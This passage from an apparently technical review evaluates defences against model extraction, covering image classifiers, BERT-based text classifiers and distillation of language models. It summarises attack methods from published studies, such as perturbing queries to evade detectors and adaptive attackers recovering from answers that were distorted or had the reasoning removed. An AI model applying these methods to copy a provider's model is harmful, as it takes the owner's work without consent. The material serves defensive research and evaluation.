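Yao and colleagues attribute the lower detection rate on CIFAR-10 to the images that CINIC-10 shares with it. The attack also copied the CIFAR-10 model far more successfully than the GTSRB model. The correct class was among the copy's top three guesses for 97% of test images on CIFAR-10, but only 34% on GTSRB, where the foreign road signs used as queries were easy to detect but poor for copying the model. Synthetic queries were effective on GTSRB but still easy to detect. A data-free attack reached 93% by the same measure, and FDINet detected it every time.

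To evade FDINet, the attacker changed each image slightly so that a public network gave it features similar to an anchor's. This cut detection by 48 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on skin cancer but had almost no effect on GTSRB, so a test on GTSRB alone would have made FDINet look robust. Diluting the traffic with normal images also took fewer extra queries on CIFAR-10. Getting 50,000 KnockoffNet queries past the detector took about 78,000 extra queries there, compared with 120,000 on GTSRB.

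FDINet also relied on training data that a real provider might lack. Its second network learns from examples of suspicious images, and on every dataset except CelebA these were different images from the same source as the attacker's. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues call a similar assumption in an earlier detector unrealistic.

### False answers to unfamiliar images

Adaptive Misinformation, a 2020 defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, assesses each query separately and needs no record of the customer. It returns correct answers for familiar images and uses a second model, trained to give wrong predictions, for unfamiliar ones. Dziedzic and colleagues object that the provider must have examples of the attacker's out-of-distribution data, which are hard to specify in advance.

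CUB200 with ImageNet queries should suit this defence, since the two datasets overlap so little. In the ModelGuard experiments by Tang and colleagues, an attacker who used only the labels got a copy with 27.27% accuracy, compared with 49.10% when the service returned only unaltered labels. An adaptive attack reached 71.61%, slightly above the 71.28% from the strongest attack on the undefended target, so the false answers must have left nearly all the useful information recoverable. An evaluation with only the label-only attack would have shown the defence reducing the copy's accuracy by 44 points from that undefended result, although the defence gave no reduction against the adaptive attack.

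Shafran and colleagues built a similar mechanism to find out how much attacks depend on answers to unfamiliar images. It works as follows:

1. The target classifies the query with its temperature set to 2, which makes it less confident.
2. If its top probability is above a threshold, the customer gets the real answer.
3. Otherwise, a separate pretrained network finds which of several reference points the query most resembles. Each class has five such points.
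4. A fixed shuffle replaces that point's class with a different one, and the mechanism draws an answer that looks like the target's usual answers for the new class.

The false answers are statistically plausible, and similar images tend to get similar answers, so the attacker can't easily filter them out. But they contain no information about the real task, and a copy trained on them uses part of its capacity to learn an invented task. When the attacker added SVHN images, the copy agreed with the false answers more often than expected by chance.

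On CIFAR-10, the attacker held some of the training images and added as many other queries as the training set contains, or 20 million in the data-free case. These extra queries greatly helped attackers who held few CIFAR-10 images when the model returned unaltered answers. When the defence returned false answers instead, accuracy fell to about what the attacker's own CIFAR-10 images would have given alone, or below it. Attackers with the fewest real images lost the most accuracy. False answers also reduced the benefit of ImageNet queries on Indoor67, CUB200 and Caltech256.

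Honest customers would pay heavily for this protection:

| Confidence threshold | Normal images given false answers | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 2.3% |

Shafran and colleagues therefore recommend using the mechanism to test how well new attacks work when unfamiliar queries return nothing useful. A better detector of unfamiliar images would do less harm to customers, but their simple version is too inaccurate for a real service.

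### Making unusual queries expensive

The proof-of-work defence of Dziedzic and colleagues gives every customer true answers but makes some wait longer for them. The provider splits its training data among many small models, 250 for MNIST and SVHN and 50 for CIFAR-10, and has them vote on each query. Disagreement suggests that the answer would reveal more about the training data. The estimate uses the chance that random noise of size σ, added to the votes, would change the winner:

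½ · Σ_{i ≠ i*} erfc((n_{i*} − n_i) / 2σ)

Here n_i is the number of votes for class i, i* is the winning class, and erfc is a standard function that falls quickly from 1 towards 0. With σ = 2, a vote of 48 to 2 gives a value very close to zero, and a vote of 26 to 24 gives about 0.24.

The provider adds up these costs for each customer and compares the total with what an honest customer would have accumulated after the same number of queries. The customer must then find a string whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, starts with k zero bits, which takes 2^k attempts on average. The required work grows exponentially with the difference between the two totals.

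The table gives the total time in seconds before and after the defence. The honest customer and the KnockoffNet attacker each sent 10,000 queries on MNIST, 24,000 on SVHN and 9,000 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns describe MixMatch, an attack that sends 8,000 images of the kind the target was trained on and also learns from another 8,000 unlabelled images.

| Target dataset | Honest customer | KnockoffNet (query data) | MixMatch | MixMatch copy's accuracy |
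|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74 → 84 | 74 → 21,283 (ImageNet) | 59 → 67 | 99.5% |
| SVHN | 833 → 859 | 833 → 33,413 (ImageNet) | 278 → 286 | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 148 → 182 | 148 → 23,921 (CIFAR-100) | 132 → 163 | 91.7% |

The slowdown for KnockoffNet is about 290-fold on MNIST, 40-fold on SVHN and 160-fold on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker's queries are close to an honest customer's in how much private information they leak. ImageNet queries leak about twice as much as normal ones on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 queries leak only 18% more, and the exponential rule turned this small difference into a long wait. An honest customer's queries could plausibly leak 18% more than normal too if the pictures were somewhat blurred or unusual.

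The defence refuses nobody, so it has no false alarms in the usual sense. The honest customers in the experiment spent 3 to 23% more time, but they all sent images from the target dataset. A fairer test would use customers equivalent to the STL-10 ones and report how long they waited.

### Attackers who hold the right images

The main objection to all these defences is that an attacker who sends in-distribution images looks like an honest customer. The MixMatch results support this objection, since with 8,000 such images the CIFAR-10 copy reached 91.7% accuracy and the attack took only 31 extra seconds. Cheng and colleagues raise the same objection when they present MISLEADER, which protects the model without sorting queries into familiar and unfamiliar ones. Shafran and colleagues go further and argue that no defence can stop such an attacker without making the model worse for legitimate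 users.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, by Atli and colleagues, had reached a similar conclusion after trying to detect KnockoffNet. According to Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, two general-purpose detectors of unfamiliar images performed poorly on the natural photographs that the attack uses as queries. Atli and colleagues then trained a detector on images from the attacker's source, but argued that a more realistic attacker, whose queries resemble normal traffic, can steal complex models and evade the known defences.

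Defenders can reply that in-distribution images are often scarce, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues explicitly limit HODA to attackers who lack them. This limit matters less for tasks where such images are hard to get. Retinal scans, for example, are much harder to collect than photographs of birds or lorries, so a detector could protect a model that grades such scans. However, the published tests mostly use datasets of everyday objects, for which suitable images are easiest to find.

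### Recognising a copy afterwards

A model owner who suspects theft can compare a rival's model with its own. With a watermark, the owner trains the target to give preset answers to a few secret inputs and checks whether the rival's model gives them too. A fingerprint leaves the target unchanged and uses inputs on which its answers are already distinctive. Both methods require the copy to pick up the target's answers through the attacker's queries. If a watermark's secret inputs look nothing like the query data, the copy may never learn the preset answers. The owner also needs access to the suspect model, so Dziedzic and colleagues point out that these methods don't work against a thief who keeps the copy private.

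Shen and colleagues compared their certified method, CREDIT, with two watermarks (Backdooring and EWE) and two fingerprints (IPGuard and UAP) on CIFAR-10. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen copy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen independent model, which is 50% for guessing.

| Method | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdooring | 58.6% | 51.9% | 74.1% | 80.3% |
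| EWE | 51.2% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 62.4% |
| IPGuard | 40.7% | 61.1% | 67.9% | 50.6% |
| UAP | 52.5% | 67.3% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An AUC of 100% means that some threshold separates the copies from the independent models tested. It doesn't show that the owner would have picked that threshold beforehand, or that the same threshold would work on another dataset. The test also probably used few models, since the rival methods' scores are consistent with nine copies and nine independent models per network. Nine independent models would be too few to show that false accusations are rare.

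The competing methods may also have performed worse than they should have, because Shen and colleagues reimplemented them without official code. Their version of IPGuard assigned random labels to the fingerprint inputs, as a watermark would, and both fingerprinting methods lowered the target model's accuracy, although fingerprinting should not change the model. The accuracy loss also depended on the dataset, as UAP left all four networks more accurate than Backdooring did on CIFAR-10 but less accurate on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet, accuracy was 84.7% with UAP and 78.1% with Backdooring on CIFAR-10, and 64.3% and 74.4% respectively on CIFAR-100.

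### Why innocent models look alike on easy tasks

The simplest comparison counts how often two models give the same label. Two models with accuracies a and b must both be right on at least a + b − 1 of the test images, and wherever both are right they agree. For two of the undefended networks trained by Shen and colleagues, ResNet and DenseNet, this gives:

CIFAR-10: 95.70% + 93.33% − 100% = 89.0%

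CIFAR-100: 80.48% + 80.34% − 100% = 60.8%

These figures are minimums, and actual agreement is probably higher because the same images tend to be hard for different models. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that hardness values from a ResNet18 and a DenseNet121 correlated at 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100.

Suppose that independently trained CIFAR-100 models agree with the target on about 70% of images, and the owner accuses any model that agrees on more than 80%. On CIFAR-10, the same rule would accuse every independently trained model as accurate as the DenseNet121 in the HODA experiments, because such a model must agree with the CIFAR-10 target used there on at least 89.3% of test images. The rule might also fail to distinguish copies from independently trained models, since the best KnockoffNet copy of that target agreed with it on only 81.4%.

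CREDIT instead compares the suspect's internal representations with the target's noisy ones. It estimates their mutual information, which measures how much one set reveals about the other. The owner accuses the suspect if the estimate exceeds

τ = β · [1 − ρ · exp(−Q·β / (η·d·V))]

where β is the upper limit that the noise places on mutual information, Q is the attacker's assumed number of queries, d is the number of values in each representation, V is the number of test images, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. Nothing in the formula measures how similar independent models are on the dataset in question.

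Shen and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of a false accusation:

exp(−2V·(τ − μ)² / C²), with C = 2(2k + 1) · ln V

Here μ is the average estimate for independent models and k is the number of neighbouring points that the estimation method uses. They treat μ as close to zero. With their 1,000 test images and the smallest k they tried, 3, C is about 96.7. One of their copies scored 2.29, so the threshold must be below 2.29 to catch it. Even with μ = 0, the formula then guarantees only that the false accusation rate is no more than about 33%. The true rate may be much lower, but the certificate doesn't prove that.

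For two models of the same task, μ should not be close to zero either. If K classes are equally common and the models disagree on a share e of the images, their predictions share at least

ln K − h(e) − e · ln(K − 1), where h(e) = −e · ln e − (1 − e) · ln(1 − e)

and the representations share at least as much as the predictions made from them. Using the protected ResNet and an independent DenseNet, e is at most 12.0% on CIFAR-10 and 39.8% on CIFAR-100. The minimum is therefore about 1.67 on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 on CIFAR-100. Label agreement is higher on the easier task, but the minimum for mutual information is higher on the task with more classes. A threshold of 2.0 that cleared innocent CIFAR-10 models would, with an exact estimate, accuse CIFAR-100 models as accurate as these.

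In a supplementary test, Shen and colleagues measured a score of only 0.04 to 0.05 for an independent model. Two accurate classifiers of the same ten classes could score that low only if the estimate missed most of what they share, which can happen with 1,000 images and 1,024 values for each. The score may also be low because Shen and colleagues define an independent model as one trained on unrelated data. A competitor who honestly trained a model for the same task, perhaps on the same public dataset, is most at risk of a false accusation. To protect that competitor, the owner would have to train many such models for each new dataset, with several architectures, and set the threshold above their scores.

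## Text classifiers and language models

A text classifier resembles an image classifier in most ways that matter for extraction. Both choose from a fixed list of classes, so researchers can check fairly directly whether the target's task and the query data have the same effects on text as on images. A language model that writes its own answers is harder to compare with an image classifier, and most tests of such models cover only mathematics.

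### Copying classifiers built on BERT

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked models built on BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text that developers train further for a particular task. They used four tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative in tone. In MNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in SQuAD, it answers questions by selecting a string of words from the passage.

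The attacker had none of the target's training data and sent either random words or text from Wikipedia. For tasks with two-part inputs, the attacker used a simple rule to build the second part from the first. The attacker sent as many queries as the target had training examples. SQuAD scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one.

| Task | Queries | Target | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Copy, Wikipedia text, labels only |
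|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| MNLI (3 classes) | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| BoolQ (2 classes) | 9,427 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% | 66.0% |
| SQuAD 1.1 (words from the passage) | 87,599 | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 | not tested |

With Wikipedia queries, the copies reached 98% of the target's score on SST-2, 95% on SQuAD, 91% on MNLI and 88% on BoolQ. The BoolQ figure overstates the copy's success, because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. The copy recovered only 4.7 of the target's 14.0 points above that level, or 34%. On SST-2, which also has two classes, it recovered about 96% of the target's lead over guessing.

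The smaller number of queries doesn't fully explain the poor BoolQ result. About 6,700 Wikipedia queries produced an SST-2 copy with 89.6% accuracy, and the BoolQ attacker had more queries than that. Even with 471,350 queries, the BoolQ copy reached only 72.7% accuracy. As with SVHN and CIFAR-10, models for two tasks with the same number of classes can differ greatly in how hard they are to copy.

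On the classification tasks where training succeeded, using random words instead of Wikipedia text as queries lowered the copy's accuracy only slightly, by 1.3 points on SST-2 and 1.5 on MNLI. On SQuAD, a question-answering task, it lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. This difference between classification and question answering depends on the query budget. With a tenth of the queries, random words lowered accuracy by 13.7 points on SST-2, 8.9 on MNLI and 11.8 on SQuAD.

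Pretraining probably explains much of why random words work on these tasks while random pixels fail on CIFAR-10. Krishna and colleagues also trained QANet, a question-answering network without BERT's pretraining. It scored 79.5 F1 when it learned from the target's answers to real SQuAD questions and 58.9 when it learned from Wikipedia queries, a drop of more than 20 points. The same change lowered the pretrained copy's score by only 4.5 points.

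The attacker lost at most 0.8 points without access to the probabilities. That is less than the 3.81 points Tang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, and it is consistent with the argument that labels are nearly sufficient when there are few classes. But these text classifiers have at most three classes, so the experiment can't show whether the loss grows with the number of classes, as it does between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

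### How much real data the attacker needs

Shafran and colleagues used MNLI as well as CIFAR-10 to test attackers who hold part of the training data. The percentages in brackets are the copy's accuracy as a share of the target's.

| Training data held | CIFAR-10 copy | MNLI copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% (83%) | 77.85% (93%) |
| 50% | 92.09% (96%) | 81.94% (98%) |
| Target's own accuracy | 95.54% | 83.64% |

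The MNLI model looks easier to copy than the CIFAR-10 model, possibly because its dataset is larger and has fewer classes, so the table doesn't show that text models are easier to copy than image models. A tenth of MNLI is about 39,000 sentence pairs, while a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. MNLI has three classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the attacker has about 13,000 examples per class on MNLI and 500 on CIFAR-10. Random guessing also scores about 33% on MNLI and 10% on CIFAR-10.

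Extra queries brought only small gains for both text and image classifiers. An attacker who held half of the MNLI training data gained at most 0.6 points by adding other text, compared with 1.4 points for the equivalent attacker on CIFAR-10. True labels also worked about as well as the target's answers, which supports the view of the target as a labelling service. On the easier SST-2 task, as on SVHN, 5% of the training data was enough for a successful copy.

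Attacks using real examples also needed far fewer queries than those using Wikipedia text. When Krishna and colleagues used BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, for both target and copy, 392,702 Wikipedia queries gave 75.7% accuracy on MNLI. Shafran and colleagues attacked a BERT-base target and got 77.85% with a tenth as many queries, using real sentence pairs. The training settings may have differed, but the same pattern appears with images, where 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave a better copy than 45,000 generated ones.

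### Defences for text classifiers

Giving false answers to unfamiliar queries removed most of those queries' benefit to the attacker on CIFAR-10, but was less effective on MNLI. For MNLI, Shafran and colleagues tested strings of random letters, random sequences of real words, and Wikipedia sentences. The sequences of real words and the Wikipedia sentences remained useful to the attacker.

The defence uses low confidence to recognise unfamiliar queries. But random sequences of real words share many common words with MNLI's sentences, and the target often classifies them with high confidence. In one example from Krishna and colleagues, a BERT model was 99.89% confident that one jumble of words contradicted another. The defence therefore gives the attacker the target's real answers to such queries. Random letters, which seldom form real words, helped the attacker much less, just as random pixels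 are much less useful against image classifiers.

Raising the confidence threshold would catch more of these queries, but it would also affect more honest customers than it would on images. At a threshold of 90%, the defence gave false answers to 32.8% of normal MNLI inputs, about twice the share on CIFAR-10, and the target's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.8%.

A different detector can recognise the same kind of text. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier on the target's internal features and scores for real MNLI examples and Wikipedia queries. It told the two apart with 99.3% accuracy and did almost as well on random words. The weak result for false answers on MNLI therefore comes largely from using confidence as the test. But they had given their detector examples of the attacker's queries. When they tested it on a kind of query it had not seen, real examples with the words shuffled,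 its accuracy fell to 87.4% on MNLI but was 99.7% on SQuAD.

Changing the dataset alone can also provide some protection. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, so a target trained on it can reply that there is no answer. It gave that reply to 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries and 97.2% of the random-word ones. The Wikipedia copy recovered 80% of the target's score, compared with 95% on SQuAD 1.1, and the random-word copy recovered 61%, compared with 87%. Krishna and colleagues point out that an attacker could discard most of the "no answer" replies before training, but they didn't test how much this would help.

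One watermarking defence returns wrong answers to 0.1% of queries, so that the model's owner can later check whether a suspect model repeats them. After three passes through the training data, an MNLI copy repeated 52.8% of the wrong answers and a SQuAD copy repeated 5.7% exactly. After ten passes, the figures were 87.2% and 74.7%. A test on MNLI alone would not show how much weaker the watermark is on SQuAD against attackers who train only briefly.

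### What changes when the target writes text

Researchers usually call the copying of a language model distillation, with the target as the "teacher" and the copy as the "student". The target writes its answer y one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the copy learns to predict each token from the question x and the tokens before it. Training reduces

−Σ_t log g(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

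where g is the copy's probability for the token that the target wrote. Each term has the same form as the loss in a label-only attack, with the whole vocabulary as the list of classes. An answer of 300 tokens therefore supplies 300 labels, and counting queries reveals little about how much information the attacker received.

Repeating a query is also useful when the target is a language model. An undefended image classifier normally gives the same answer each time, but a language model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it can answer one question in many ways. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that researchers state the number of distinct questions separately from the number of queries, and state what the service lets a customer control and see.

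A general-purpose model has no single target dataset, so researchers test the copy on benchmarks they choose. Many experiments draw the queries from the training part of the same benchmark, which gives the attacker the equivalent of original data. There is too little evidence on badly matched text queries, the equivalent of sending ImageNet photographs to a bird classifier, to compare text with images. The main results also measure the copy's accuracy but not its fidelity.

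The final result in a language model's written answer, such as the number that solves a mathematics problem, most closely corresponds to an image classifier's label, and the reasoning corresponds to the probabilities. Subtracting the accuracy of a copy trained only on final results from that of a copy trained on full answers gives a rough measure of the room for defence.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on answers from three commercial models and tested the copies on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The copies scored 51.8 to 54.8% on GSM8K and 12.1 to 16.3% on MATH. The same model trained only on questions and final results scored 3.4% and 11.3% respectively. Training on the commercial models' answers therefore added about 48 to 51 points on GSM8K but only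 1 to 5 on MATH. The small model may have been too weak to learn much from solutions to competition problems.

### Removing the reasoning

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) provides the clearest comparison across different kinds of task. The target was Qwen3-14B, and the copy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family. The attacker sent the target 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang then tested the copy on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), the programming tasks in HumanEval+, and the conversations in MT-Bench, which a language model scores from 1 to 10.

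The table shows the copy's scores under the strongest version of each defence.

| Defence | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval+) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Paraphrase every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
| Give wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| Remove the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |

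Removing the reasoning more than halved the copy's mathematics score but did not lower its coding score. Jiang reports an average reduction of 19% across the three benchmarks, which does not represent any of them well. Wrong answers affected conversation most, and paraphrasing had no consistent effect on any task.

The defence removed much less from the programming answers. For a mathematics problem it kept only the final result, but for a programming task it kept the whole function and removed the explanatory comments. Jiang suggests that the code itself contains the reasoning the copy needs. The coding gain is also small, since the copy solved four more of the 164 problems in HumanEval+.

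The code result may not measure extraction at all, because the copy started from a capable model and Jiang's main results don't include that model's coding performance before training. If it could already solve most of the problems, training on the target's answers could improve it only a little, and a defence would have little improvement to prevent. Image experiments have a similar problem when the copy starts from ImageNet weights, but the copy still has to learn the target's classes.

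The mathematics result also needs caution, because the same defence reduced the target's own score on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%. A filter that removed only the reasoning steps would have left the final results and the score unchanged. The filter may have lost or damaged many final results, in which case the copy's 31.4% reflects faulty training data as well as missing reasoning. Either way, honest customers would have received almost useless mathematics answers.

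In 2026, Ma and colleagues published another defence, which rewrites the target's reasoning. They reported that it cut a copy's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the target's own accuracy rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten answers Ma's group released and found that the median length of the reasoning fell from 240 words to two, so for most questions the defence had in effect removed the reasoning. Its success on GSM8K therefore gives little reason to expect protection on tasks such as programming, where the final answer contains most of the information needed to train a copy.

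### Distorting the reasoning

Other defences keep the reasoning but make it worse for training. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), a 2025 method, shifts the target's choice of each token towards ones that it estimates will harm a copy, using a small stand-in model. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper method called Product-of-Experts (PoE). If the target gives a token probability f and the stand-in gives it h, the service picks tokens with probabilities proportional to

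f^(1−γ) · h^γ

where γ sets the strength. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the target prefers the first by 80 to 20, and the stand-in prefers the second by the same margin. With γ = 0.65, the probability of the first token falls from 80% to about 40%.

Allouah and colleagues tested both defences with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the target and Llama-3.2-3B as the copy. The ordinary attacker trains on every answer equally, and the adaptive attacker gives more weight to the answers that seem most useful.

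| Benchmark | Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, ordinary attacker | Copy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

Against the ordinary attacker, ADS lowered the copy's accuracy by 23 percentage points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH. Both drops were about 40% of the undefended copy's accuracy, so the defence looks equally effective on the two benchmarks in relative terms, although the drop in points was almost four times as large on GSM8K.

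The adaptive attacker recovered most of the loss, so ADS then lowered the copy's score by 5.2 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH. With only three runs and standard errors of up to about one point, the MATH difference could be due to chance. As with the image defences, testing against an unprepared attacker greatly overstated the protection.

Libon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ADS on GSM8K. In the original evaluation, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% at a setting that lowered the target's by 20%. When they let the attacker clean up the collected text and send more queries per question, the copy recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the defence's weaker settings. Both evaluations used the same dataset, so a difference between two published results on GSM8K and MATH may come from the attackers rather than the tasks.

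For services that reveal token probabilities as well as text, *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a learned transformation of the scores behind those probabilities. Copies trained on the altered scores consistently did worse, and some did worse than copies trained on the correct answers alone. The tests included MATH as a harder benchmark but didn't measure what a copy could learn from the text alone.

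### Changing the style of the answers

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tests a defence on both written solutions and multiple-choice questions. When a separate detector flags a customer, the service alters the target model's internal activations so that it answers in an awkward style. The model may open with an irrelevant digression, try a wrong method before correcting itself, use dense jargon or reason informally. Its final answer is usually still correct.

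With a mixture of the four styles, three of the four copies lost between 9% and just over 11% on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the losses ranged from about 6% to 12%. The effect was much smaller on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Ngo and Chattopadhyay suggest that the listed options make the right answer easier to find. They designed the styles using questions from both ARC and GSM8K, so the weak result on ARC isn't simply a failure to transfer to an unfamiliar task.

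The most harmful style also varied with the benchmark and the copy. Digressions did the most damage on GSM8K, lowering one copy's accuracy by up to 32%. Wrong first attempts generally did the most on MATH-500, although informal prose did more harm there to a copy based on Llama-3.1-8B. A provider who chose a style by testing one copy on one benchmark could easily choose the wrong style for another copy or benchmark. None of the styles reliably stops a determined attacker, because a capable language model can rewrite the answers in plain prose, and copies trained on the rewritten text learned well again.

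The multiple-choice results resemble those on CIFAR-10, where defences had little effect because a label from a short list was nearly enough to train a copy. But a language model may be able to answer many of the questions correctly before the attack, which would produce the same small effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to score each copy before training and then train it on the chosen options alone.

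## How far a result from one dataset carries over

Readers of a defence paper usually want to know whether a method that worked on the datasets its inventors chose would also protect a different model, and whether it would still do better than the alternatives. The ModelGuard experiments allow a direct check of whether a defence keeps its advantage, because Tang and colleagues tested seven defences against the same 12 attacks on each of four datasets.

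### Ranking seven defences on four datasets

The table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any of the 12 attacks produced. The number in brackets is the defence's rank on that dataset, where 1 is the best protection (the least accurate copy).

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelGuard-S | 85.36% (1) | 59.74% (1) | 75.17% (1) | 55.56% (2) |
| ModelGuard-W | 85.63% (2) | 62.54% (3) | 80.83% (3) | 67.69% (4) |
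| Labels only | 86.16% (3) | 61.19% (2) | 75.81% (2) | 53.33% (1) |
| Reverse sigmoid | 86.58% (4) | 65.44% (6) | 82.81% (7) | 71.35% (6) |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 87.13% (5) | 65.59% (7) | 82.78% (5) | 71.61% (7) |
| MAD | 87.20% (6) | 65.25% (5) | 82.80% (6) | 71.16% (5) |
| Rounding | 87.37% (7) | 64.83% (4) | 81.76% (4) | 66.33% (3) |
| Highest minus lowest | 2.01 points | 5.85 points | 7.64 points | 18.28 points |

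Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well two such rankings agree. For every pair of defences, one checks whether both datasets put the two in the same order. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and 0 when as many pairs agree as disagree. Seven defences form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs.

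Between CIFAR-10 and CUB200, eight pairs change order. Label-only output overtakes both versions of ModelGuard (two pairs). Rounding overtakes ModelGuard-W, the reverse sigmoid, Adaptive Misinformation and MAD (four pairs). MAD overtakes the reverse sigmoid and Adaptive Misinformation (two pairs). The other 13 pairs keep their order, so

τ = (13 − 8) / 21 = 0.24

The same calculation for all six pairs of datasets gives:

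| | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Caltech256 | | | 0.62 |

The CIFAR-10 ranking differs most from the others. Two random orderings of seven items reach a τ of at least 0.24 28% of the time, at least 0.43 12% of the time, at least 0.62 about 3% of the time, and at least 0.81 about 0.5% of the time. Someone who knew only the CIFAR-10 ranking would have correctly expected ModelGuard-S to do well on the other datasets, but could have predicted little about the rest of the order.

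### How much of the disagreement is noise

The seven CIFAR-10 results are so close together that chance could have changed the order of some of them. Defences next to each other in the ranking are 0.34 points apart on average, or 34 of the 10,000 test images. An accuracy of 86% on that many images has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.86 × 0.14 / 10,000), or 0.35 points. Part of this error cancels when two copies are tested on the same images, but random variation in training adds to it.

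Tang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. They drew the query images once, with a fixed random seed, and used the same images for every defence. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show whether another draw would rank the defences in the same order. They also found that the partial Bayes attack's results fluctuated, which they attribute to the random sampling of its table of possible answers.

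The other datasets have near-ties too. On Caltech256, the three least effective defences are within 0.03 points of one another, or about two test photographs, so their order there is meaningless.

By contrast, rounding's poor rank on CIFAR-10 has a plausible cause, since rounding removes much less information with ten classes than with 200. Half of CIFAR-10's disagreements with each of the other datasets involve rounding. Without it, CIFAR-10's correlations rise to 0.60 with CIFAR-100 and Caltech256 and to 0.47 with CUB200, while those among the other three datasets range from 0.60 to 0.87.

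CIFAR-10 still agrees least with the other datasets when the defences are ranked by the highest fidelity of any copy instead of the highest accuracy, but the margin is smaller. Its correlations with the others are between 0.43 and 0.62, and the other three correlations are all 0.81.

The top of the CIFAR-10 ranking also depends on an attack that was not tested. As explained earlier, smoothing the labels would give an attacker at least 86.16% accuracy against either version of ModelGuard, so neither would do better than label-only output. CIFAR-10 would then provide no evidence for preferring any of the three, and the range across all seven defences would shrink from 2.01 points to 1.21.

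Seven defences from one study are a small sample, and the six correlations aren't independent because they are calculated from the same four rankings. The correlations are a good reason not to assume that a detailed ranking of defences on CIFAR-10 will hold on other datasets, but they don't establish that CIFAR-10 rankings generally differ from those on harder datasets.

### The same comparison in a second study

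Chen and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment when they introduced QUEEN, with the same four datasets, query pools and types of network. They tested eight defences: the seven above except ModelGuard-S, plus QUEEN itself and EMDP, which adds random noise to the probabilities. The CIFAR-10 ranking agrees fairly well with the others, unlike in the ModelGuard results, where agreement was weak. Its τ is 0.79 with both CIFAR-100 and CUB200 and 0.64 with Caltech256.

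One can also hold the dataset fixed and compare the two studies on the six defences they share:

| Dataset | Agreement between the two studies (τ) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 |
| Caltech256 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.20 |
| CUB200 | 0.07 |

Both studies put the six defences in exactly the same order on CIFAR-10, even though that ranking should have been the least reliable if smaller gaps made rankings less reliable. Two random orderings would match once in 720 attempts, so the CIFAR-10 order is probably not pure noise, at least for this way of running the experiment.

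The agreement may be less independent than it looks. The *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix* by Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) links to public code and explains how to reproduce the main ModelGuard results. A later group that reuses such code may also use the same settings, including the random seed. However, the CIFAR-10 targets were different models, since one had 93.70% accuracy and the other 92.74%.

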